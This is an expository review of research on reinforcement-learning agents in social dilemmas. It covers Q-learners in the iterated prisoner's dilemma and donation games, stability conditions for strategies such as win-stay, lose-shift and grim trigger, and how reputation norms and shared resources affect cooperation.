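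In this game, a cooperator loses c and the other player gains 1 + c, so the payoffs are R = 1, S = −c, T = 1 + c and P = 0. (Zheng and colleagues write b for c.) Both players move and learn at the same time, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and their Q-values start at random values between 0 and 1. Each player remembers one move from the previous round.

| What the players remember | Low c | High c |
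| --- | --- | --- |
| Each remembers the opponent's move | cooperation is unstable | mutual defection |
| Each remembers its own move | stable cooperation up to about 0.22; either outcome can lock in up to about 0.32 | mutual defection |
| Both remember the same player's move | repeated switching between cooperation and defection at 0.2 and 0.3 | mutual defection at 0.4 |

Players that remember only the opponent's move did worst, even though they could learn tit-for-tat, which means copying the opponent's last move. At c = 0.2, cooperation did not emerge at any combination of α and γ that Zheng and colleagues tried. Even if both players begin by preferring cooperation in both states, occasional trials of defection bring high payoffs, and one player starts to exploit the other. The exploited player keeps cooperating for a while and then starts defecting too, until neither prefers cooperation.

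Pairs in which both players remember the same player's move reached full cooperation about ten times faster than pairs in which each remembers its own. They also cooperated more when c was above 0.26 (about 25% compared with 15% at c = 0.3), but less when it was below 0.26. The claim in the paper's introduction that they cooperate the most overall is therefore too strong.

### Collapse and recovery when both remember the same player's move

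The leader is the player whose move both players remember, and the follower is the other player. The state is the leader's last move, so only the leader can change it. The table shows a typical sequence at c = 0.2, with the leader's preferred move first in each pair.

| Phase | After the leader cooperated | After the leader defected | Average payoffs (leader, follower) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
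| Start | D, C | D, D | 0, 0 |
| Alternation | D, C | C, D | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Cooperation | C, C | C, D | 1, 1 |
| Exploitation | C, D | C, D | −0.2, 1.2 |
| Punishment | D, D | C, D | −0.1, 0.6 |
| Collapse | D, D | D, D | 0, 0 |

At the start, both players defect and earn nothing, so their estimates for defecting fall. The leader is the first to switch to cooperating after its own defection, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. If the leader happens to cooperate twice in a row, it earns 1, and the follower cooperates again in the next round. The leader therefore soon learns to keep cooperating.

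Mutual cooperation does not last, because defecting has different consequences for the two players. If the follower defects once, it earns 1.2 and the state stays the same, so cooperation resumes. If the leader defects once, it also earns 1.2, but in the next round the follower defects while the leader cooperates, and the leader loses 0.2. The follower's estimated value of defecting therefore rises faster than the leader's, and the follower begins to exploit the leader.

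The leader at first keeps cooperating because its estimate for cooperating is still high from the period of mutual cooperation. Once this estimate falls far enough, the leader defects every other round. The follower's average payoff drops to 0.6, less than the 1 it earned from mutual cooperation, and it learns to cooperate again. Zheng and colleagues compare this to punishment, but the leader has no memory of the follower's moves and responds only to its own falling payoffs.

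This sequence of exploitation, punishment and renewed cooperation repeats many times, with the cooperation level averaging above 80%. But each punishment leaves the leader with a lower estimate of the value of cooperating after its own defection, because in every other round it cooperates while the follower defects. Once the leader prefers to defect in that state, the pair cannot return to cooperation, and both players always defect.

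As in Compte's stateless pairs, recovery starts when both learners happen to explore and cooperate in the same round, which here occurs about once in 40,000 rounds. Both then come to prefer cooperating after the leader has defected. Further alternation between exploitation and punishment lowers their estimates for defecting after the leader has cooperated. When the leader next cooperates, both see the same change of state, and mutual cooperation resumes.

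### Remembering both moves

Each player in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) remembers both moves from the last round. So the four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first.

With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, both players learn to behave much like win-stay, lose-shift, and cooperation remains high. This strategy repeats a move that earned R or T and changes a move that earned S or P, so a player cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if their moves differed.

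With a higher learning rate or a lower discount factor, the players become tolerant of defection, and cooperation breaks down until both always defect. Ding and colleagues therefore regard tolerance as a possible warning sign of collapse. Exploration can help or harm cooperation, depending on the patterns of joint behaviour the pair has learned.

Win-stay, lose-shift has an advantage over two better-known strategies when somebody defects by accident. Grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation. If both players use the same strategy and player 1 defects once, the next rounds are:

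| Strategy | Accident | Next round | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

### A test for stable policies

Geng and colleagues derive a test for which of these strategies Q-learners can sustain. A policy gives a preferred move for every state. If both agents follow their policies except when they explore, the partner's behaviour is fixed, so every move in every state has a definite value, equal to the expected payoff now plus the discounted value of following the policy afterwards. The policies pass if the preferred move has the higher value in every state.

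Policies that pass the test are stable against small errors in the Q-values. For example, if the policy's preferred move is better by at least 1 in every state, agents still prefer the same moves when every Q-value is wrong by less than 0.5. Each agent's partner then keeps behaving the same way, and learning corrects the errors. If the policy's preferred move has the lower value in even one state, no equilibrium with that policy exists. The test assumes a small learning rate, and passing it does not guarantee that agents will learn the policy.

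For a donation game with benefit b and cost c, the conditions are easy to derive if exploration is very rare. Under grim trigger, the values after mutual cooperation are

cooperate: (b − c)/(1 − γ)

defect: b

The second line has no future term because both players defect forever after the first defection. Cooperating has the higher value if b − c > b(1 − γ), which simplifies to

γ > c/b

In the other three states, the partner will defect in this round and all later ones. Cooperating would cost c and bring nothing in return, so grim trigger correctly defects.

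Under win-stay, lose-shift, steady cooperation has the value V = (b − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects once earns b, then nothing in the following round because both defect, and then returns to cooperation:

cooperate: V

defect: b + γ²V

Cooperating has the higher value if V(1 − γ²) > b. Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), this becomes (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, or

γ > c/(b − c)

Defecting saves c now but loses b − c in the next round, so cooperating is better only if the discounted loss is larger than the saving. The same calculation applies after mutual defection. If the last two moves differed, the partner is about to defect. Defecting too is then always the better move, because it avoids the cost c and brings cooperation back a round sooner.

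Win-stay, lose-shift needs a higher discount factor than grim trigger because its punishment lasts only one round. If b is 2c or less, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. With more exploration, the conditions change. For b = 5 and c = 1, Geng and colleagues' formulas give:

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger is stable for γ | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | above 0.20 | above 0.25 |
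| 0.01 | 0.20 to 0.985 | above 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 to 0.89 | above 0.32 |

Grim trigger has an upper limit on the discount factor γ because two defecting players can resume cooperation if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient agent no longer prefers to defect, because the small chance of returning to long-lasting cooperation outweighs the payoff lost by trying. In simulations at γ = 0.999, agents that began by always defecting ended up with win-stay, lose-shift.

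### Why tit-for-tat fails, and why one remembered move is not enough

Tit-for-tat cooperates in some states and defects in others, but against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, the same move is better in every state. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c now and makes the partner cooperate in the next round, which is worth γb. The agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above c/b, even when the partner has just defected, and defect if γ is below c/b, even when the partner has just cooperated. A Q-learner facing tit-for-tat thus learns either to always cooperate or to always defect. Always cooperating is not stable either, because an agent whose partner cooperates regardless has no reason to give up c.

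Applied to the three kinds of pairs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the test rules out everything except mutual defection.

If each player remembers only the opponent's move, an agent's next state is the move the opponent is making now, which the agent cannot influence. The opponent responds one round later, but the agent attributes the resulting payoff to the move it makes in that round. The values of cooperating and defecting therefore include the same future rewards, and defecting is worth c more. If each player remembers only its own move, neither responds to the other, and defecting is again better by c. With a leader and a follower, the leader does not remember the follower's moves, so the follower loses nothing later by defecting, and the leader's best reply to constant defection is also to defect.

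Cooperation in these experiments must therefore depend on the players still learning, as it did in stateless pairs. This is consistent with the repeated collapses but does not explain the thresholds at 0.22 and 0.32. The simulations used a learning rate of 0.1, which is high enough for a few unusual rounds to outweigh the long-run averages that the test uses.

Win-stay, lose-shift would pass the test for c up to about 0.87 if both players remembered both moves and the game, γ and ε stayed the same. An agent's own move would then be part of its next state, so it could learn how its partner responds to that move.

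### From constant defection to cooperation

Constant defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not explain how learners reach it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can reach it in self-play, where a single Q-table chooses both players' moves.

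Consider the shared-pool game from the stateless experiments, with R = 3.6, P = 2 and γ = 0.6. Without exploration, learning goes through three phases:

| Phase | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | D | D | the value of defecting after DD falls towards 5 |
| Alternation | C | D | the value of defecting after CC falls towards 6.5 |
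| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | the value of cooperating after CC rises towards 9 |

Each change of phase requires suitable starting values. The value of cooperating after mutual defection must start above 5, or the agent never tries it, and the proof also requires this value to start below 6.5. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9, or the agent keeps alternating or does not settle as the proof requires. These values are optimistic for an agent that has only experienced mutual defection.

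The agent does not learn the retaliatory part of win-stay, lose-shift in this version. The two players share a table and never explore, so they always make the same move and never reach CD or DC. Their preference for defecting in those states comes from the table's initial values.

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that, if the learning and exploration rates are small enough, an agent that explores reaches either the alternating policy or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability. This guarantee is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the alternating policy cooperates only half the time and is not an equilibrium. In experiments with optimistic starts, low learning and exploration rates usually led to cooperation. A neural network that learned Q-values by playing against itself also went from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift.

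Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on self-play. Self-play makes it easier for the learners to move away from defection here, as it did in the stag hunt.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate learners that used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Expected SARSA updates its estimates using the average value of the agent's possible next moves, weighted by their probabilities, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value. The same three policies are stable: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift.

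When the updates used exact averages, which removed all randomness, at most 40–50% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift from random starting values, and only if the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. When agents instead learned from batches of a few thousand actual rounds, with discount factor γ = 0.99, learning rate α = 0.3 and exploration rate ε = 0.1, the share rose to over 80%, even though the learning rate was above the limit for exact averages.

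Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges pairs from constant defection and grim trigger more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. The simulations support this, since the shares of the first two policies rose and then fell while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. But more noise did not always increase cooperation. There was little cooperation at ε = 0.3, and varying the batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 had no consistent effect. Learning was also slow, with agents taking on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation with batches and about a million when they updated after every round.

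### Partners and strangers

Win-stay, lose-shift works in a fixed pair because both players remember the same round. If one defects, the other responds immediately, and they return to cooperation together. In a well-mixed population where agents meet a new partner every round, each agent remembers a round with someone other than its current partner.

Suppose 10,000 such agents all follow win-stay, lose-shift and one of them defects by accident. The defector and its victim both remember different moves, so both defect against their next partners. If a share d of the population defects in one round, the share in the next round is

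2d(1 − d)

The number of defectors therefore almost doubles every round at first, and after about 15 rounds half the population is defecting. In a fixed pair, the same accident would have ended after two rounds.

Exploration constantly sets off such waves, so cooperation stays at about 50%. An agent that defects saves c, and its next partner almost certainly doesn't know about the defection. Defecting is therefore better in every state, so win-stay, lose-shift fails the test among strangers.

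### How many neighbours to watch

Agents on a network lie between these two cases, because they keep the same partners but usually have several. In the experiment by Ku and colleagues, 2,500 agents on a square lattice remember how many of their neighbours cooperated in the last round. They play the same game as in Zheng and colleagues' work, with c = 0.1 and the same learning parameters, and the number of neighbours varies from 1 to 12.

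Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents defected almost all the time except when exploring. With three, a typical spell of cooperation lasted about 6 rounds and a spell of defection about 15. With twelve, agents usually went back to defecting after a single round of cooperation. On networks with hubs, cooperation peaked at four neighbours.

Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. An agent with twelve neighbours has 13 states, and it gets little practice in those where most neighbours cooperate because they rarely occur. The effect of the learning rate, α, supports this explanation. A higher α reduced cooperation among agents with few neighbours but increased it among agents with many, which learn from fewer examples of each state.

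Like pairs that remember only the opponent's move, the lattice agents do not include their own move in their state. They therefore cannot learn how their neighbours respond to it, and by the stability test defecting is better by 0.1 in every state. In the simulations with three and four neighbours, agents on average valued defecting more highly in every state, although some individuals preferred to cooperate. Cooperation was also negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or below, whatever the number of neighbours.

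The comparison of pairs isolates the effect of information more cleanly than the experiment does, because in the experiment an agent with more neighbours also plays more games in each round and learns from the average payoff. Some of the difference may therefore come from having more partners rather than knowing more about them.

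## Reputation and a shared resource as states

Win-stay, lose-shift fails among strangers because an agent's next partner does not know what the agent did last. A reputation passes that information on, and a shared resource can have a similar effect without any record of who did what. In both cases an agent's move changes the state, which affects the agent's later payoffs. Geng and colleagues apply their stability test to both kinds of state, checking whether the prescribed move has the higher value in every state.

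### Reputation among strangers

The reputation model has a well-mixed population of 100 agents. The simulation repeatedly draws two at random to play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent has a good or bad reputation. A player sees its partner's reputation with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise treats the partner as good. The player's state combines its own reputation with its view of the partner. Under a norm called image scoring, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting a bad one, whoever the partner is.

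The discriminating strategy cooperates with partners who appear good and defects against those who appear bad. Suppose everyone follows it and all reputations are good. An agent that defects saves c now, but in its next game the partner notices the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. The agent can restore its reputation by cooperating in that game, so the loss ends there. Cooperating is therefore better if γqb > c, or

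γq > c/b

Here c/b is 0.2, so at q = 0.9 the discount factor must exceed 0.22 for cooperating to be worth more than defecting. The simulation used γ = 0.999, which gives γq = 0.899 and makes cooperating worth about 3.5 more.

The result depends on each agent's state including its own reputation. If agents saw only their partner's reputation, defecting would seem better by c, as it does in pairs that remember only the opponent's move.

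In the simulation, agents that began by preferring defection moved to the discriminating strategy. But they learned only part of it, because Geng and colleagues made them defect against partners who appeared bad. Under image scoring, cooperating with either a good or a bad partner earns a good reputation, at the same cost c and with the same later gain γqb. Without the restriction, agents would therefore cooperate with bad partners whenever they gained by cooperating with good ones, and nobody would punish defection; tit-for-tat fails in pairs for the same reason.

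The forced defections may also have helped agents abandon defection. Exploration starts at ε = 1, so at first every free move is random. A partner then cooperates half the time with an agent it considers good and never with one it considers bad, so a good reputation is already valuable. While agents still prefer to defect, cooperating is worth more than defecting if γqbε/2 > c, which here requires ε > 0.44. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from defection to sampling noise, but early exploration might have been enough in this case.

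The condition γq > c/b also assumes that all reputations are good. In practice bad reputations spread, because an agent that defects against a bad partner becomes bad too. Let u be the share of agents with a bad reputation. An agent ends a game with a bad reputation if it sees that its partner is bad, or if it defects by exploration. The share is steady when

u = qu + (1 − qu)ε/2

At the final exploration rate of ε = 0.01, this gives u = 5% for q = 0.9, 33% for q = 0.99 and 100% for q = 1. Better information strengthens the incentive to cooperate, but under this norm it also prevents bad reputations from disappearing.

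### Norms that excuse justified defection

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight combinations of norm and strategy, known as the leading eight, that avoid this problem. Under all of them, cooperating with a good partner earns a good reputation and defecting against one earns a bad reputation. A good agent that defects against a bad partner stays good. The norms differ in the reputation they assign in three other cases: when a good agent cooperates with a bad partner, when a bad agent cooperates with a bad partner, and when a bad agent defects against a bad partner.

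Agents now have a reason to punish bad partners without being forced, because punishing saves c and does not damage a good agent's reputation. Geng and colleagues find that all eight strategies are stable if γ > c/b and agents almost always see reputations and rarely explore. In their simulations, agents that started by always defecting could reach each of the eight.

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent experiment that had much less success. It randomly matched ten Q-learners under stern judging, one of the eight norms, which counts an agent as good only if it has just cooperated with a good partner or defected against a bad one. The stability condition is easily met at γ = 0.99 and b/c = 5, but the agents cooperated hardly more than under a norm that gives everyone a bad reputation. Even at b/c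 = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Models in which agents imitate each other predict about 70% at b/c = 5.

Defection is stable too, and most of the learners ended up there. Cooperation became reliable once 20% of the agents were fixed discriminators that did not learn. A short calculation gives almost the same threshold. Among defectors, a good reputation helps only if the next partner is a discriminator. With two discriminators among a learner's nine possible partners, cooperating with a good partner yields an expected later gain of 0.99 × 2/9 × 5 = 1.1, more than its cost of 1. With only one, the gain is 0.55. Without fixed agents, about a fifth of the population would have to start discriminating at nearly the same time. (One sentence in the paper describes the state as the opponent's reputation alone, but the strategies it reports use both reputations.)

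The two studies may disagree because their agents learned differently. Anastassacos and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant exploration rate of 10%, whereas Geng and colleagues, in their main simulations, used a learning rate of 0.1 and began with random moves. A lower learning rate means less noise and fewer chances to escape defection.

Both studies supply the norm from outside. When Anastassacos and colleagues also had the agents learn how to judge each other, with no direct reward for judging, the agents again learned to defect. Even with half the population fixed as discriminators, the learners reached only 30% cooperation.

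### A resource shared by two agents

In the resource model of Geng and colleagues, two agents play a donation game whose benefit depends on a resource. Cooperating always costs c, but the partner receives b_A when the resource is good and b_B when it is bad. The resource is good in the next round if both agents cooperate and bad if either defects. The agents see the condition of the resource but do not remember each other's moves.

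Suppose both always cooperate. The Q-values of cooperating in the two conditions are

Q(A, C) = b_A − c + γQ(A, C)

Q(B, C) = b_B − c + γQ(A, C)

They differ by b_A − b_B, because the resource recovers after one round. An agent that defects in either condition saves c and makes the next round bad instead of good, which costs it γ(b_A − b_B). Cooperating is therefore better if

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the Q-values are:

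| Resource | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 40.0 | 38.3 |
| Bad | 37.0 | 35.3 |

Cooperating is better by 1.7 in both rows, so unconditional cooperation is stable here, although it never is in an ordinary repeated donation game. Damage to the resource deters defection, as a partner's retaliation otherwise would. If the difference between b_A and b_B is no larger than c, however, no discount factor is high enough to make unconditional cooperation stable.

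Two other policies can be stable. One is constant defection, and the other is to cooperate while the resource is good and defect while it is bad. The second needs only γ > c/b_A, or 0.2, because a single defection permanently ruins the resource. Like grim trigger, it becomes unstable when agents are very patient and sometimes explore. At ε = 0.01, it is stable only up to γ = 0.985.

The simulation used γ = 0.999, and pairs that started with defection learned to cooperate in both conditions. Early exploration cannot explain this here, because defecting is better by 0.25 even when the partner moves completely at random. The learners therefore needed some luck in their samples.

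### How large the group can be

Geng and colleagues extend the resource model to public goods games, which agents play in groups of k on a network. Each cooperator contributes c, the game multiplies the contributions by a factor r, and all k members share the result equally. A cooperator gets back rc/k from its own contribution, so defecting saves c(1 − r/k). The factor r equals r_A when the resource is good and r_B when it is bad.

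A good resource turns bad with a probability equal to the share of defectors in the group. It recovers only if everyone cooperates. If all the others cooperate, one defector therefore causes a 1/k chance of a bad round, which would cost it c(r_A − r_B). Cooperating in the good condition is better if

c(1 − r_A/k) < γc(r_A − r_B)/k

Multiplying by k/c and rearranging gives the limit on group size:

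k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

In the bad condition, a single defector prevents recovery regardless of group size. This sets no further limit if γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1.

With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 2.8 + 0.999 × 1.6 = 4.4, so full cooperation is stable in groups of three or four. For c = 1, the two sides of the comparison are:

| Group size | Saved now by defecting | Expected later loss |
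| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

A larger group affects both columns. Each contributor gets back less of its own contribution, and its influence on the resource falls as 1/k, just as one agent's influence on the cooperation level falls as 1/N in a large population. Making the agents more patient hardly helps, since the limit stays at 4.4 even as γ approaches 1. In simulations with 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew.

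A harsher consequence can make up for this dilution. If agents cooperate only while the resource is good, one bad round leads to permanent defection. The formula for this policy then allows groups of up to about 1,800 at γ = 0.999, assuming that nobody explores. At ε = 0.01, random defections would ruin the resource after about 200 rounds on average, and it would almost never recover.

### Learners that cannot see the resource

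The agents in *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies* also change a resource, but they cannot see it. They form a well-mixed population and learn by the same stateless rule as the agents in Di and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Both moves earn −1 when the resource is poor. When it is rich, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 1 − c.

In one version, 60 agents share a resource that is rich only while at least 70% of them cooperate, with c = 0.2. The resource is poor for the first 688 steps, both estimates approach −1, and the agents choose almost at random. At step 689, enough agents happen to cooperate at the same time to make the resource rich. As in the prisoner's dilemma cycles, the jump in payoffs makes agents keep repeating the move they have just made, so the resource stays rich.

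Exploration then slowly narrows the gap between each agent's two estimates. At step 820, the gap was at least 0.5 for every agent, and the group recovered from a brief disturbance. By step 1080, the gap was below 0.3 for nine agents, and a similar disturbance ended cooperation, although the cooperation level had shown no sign of this beforehand. The agents went back to random choices, and the cycle repeated.

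This cycle depends on a small population to start. If each of 60 agents cooperates half the time, independently of the others, at least 42 (70%) cooperate in the same step about once every 750 steps, which fits the wait in the simulation. With 200 agents, reaching 70% would take more than 100 million steps on average.

A second version, with 100 agents and a resource that changes gradually, does not need such a coincidence. Agents settle on their current moves as soon as the resource starts to recover. Cooperators later switch to defecting one by one, and the resource declines again. These oscillations also persist.

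A hidden resource does not always cause lasting cycles, since the Boltzmann learners of Wang and colleagues settle into a steady state. When cooperation and the resource reinforce each other, the outcome can depend on how quickly the resource reacts. If cooperation starts low, the equations predict depletion when the resource reacts quickly, but high cooperation when it reacts slowly enough for the agents to adapt first.

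*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Promote Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses cross learning, which adjusts the probabilities of moves directly instead of estimating their values. Its equations for a resource on a network can produce endless cycles, but the learning simulations it shows settle down. The learners also play against copies of themselves, and the network appears only as an adjustment to their payoffs.

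| Model | Who interacts | Do agents see the state? | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation, Geng and colleagues | well-mixed population | usually | settles on discriminating |
| Reputation, Anastassacos and colleagues | well-mixed population | yes | mostly settles on defection |
| Resource, Geng and colleagues | pair | yes | settles on cooperation |
| Public goods, Geng and colleagues | groups on a network | yes | cooperation mainly in small groups |
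| Resource, *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies* | well-mixed population | no | lasting oscillation |
| Resource, Wang and colleagues | network | no | settles |

Geng and colleagues plot averages over 100 runs. Averaging could hide cycles that peak at different times in different runs, but not if nearly every agent ends up with the same strategy. They report one lasting cycle, in a well-mixed population whose agents learn which repeated-game strategy to use. The agents keep switching between three strategies, but cooperation stays close to 100%.

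The table cannot show whether seeing the state prevents oscillation, because the agents that see it also value future payoffs, whereas those in the two hidden-resource models do not. Even far-sighted agents might gain little from seeing the resource in the 60-agent model. If 44 agents cooperate, one of them can defect and earn 0.2 more without harming the resource. If exactly 42 cooperate, a single defection makes the resource poor. The resource is rich in both cases, so an agent would need the number of cooperators in its state to know when its cooperation matters.
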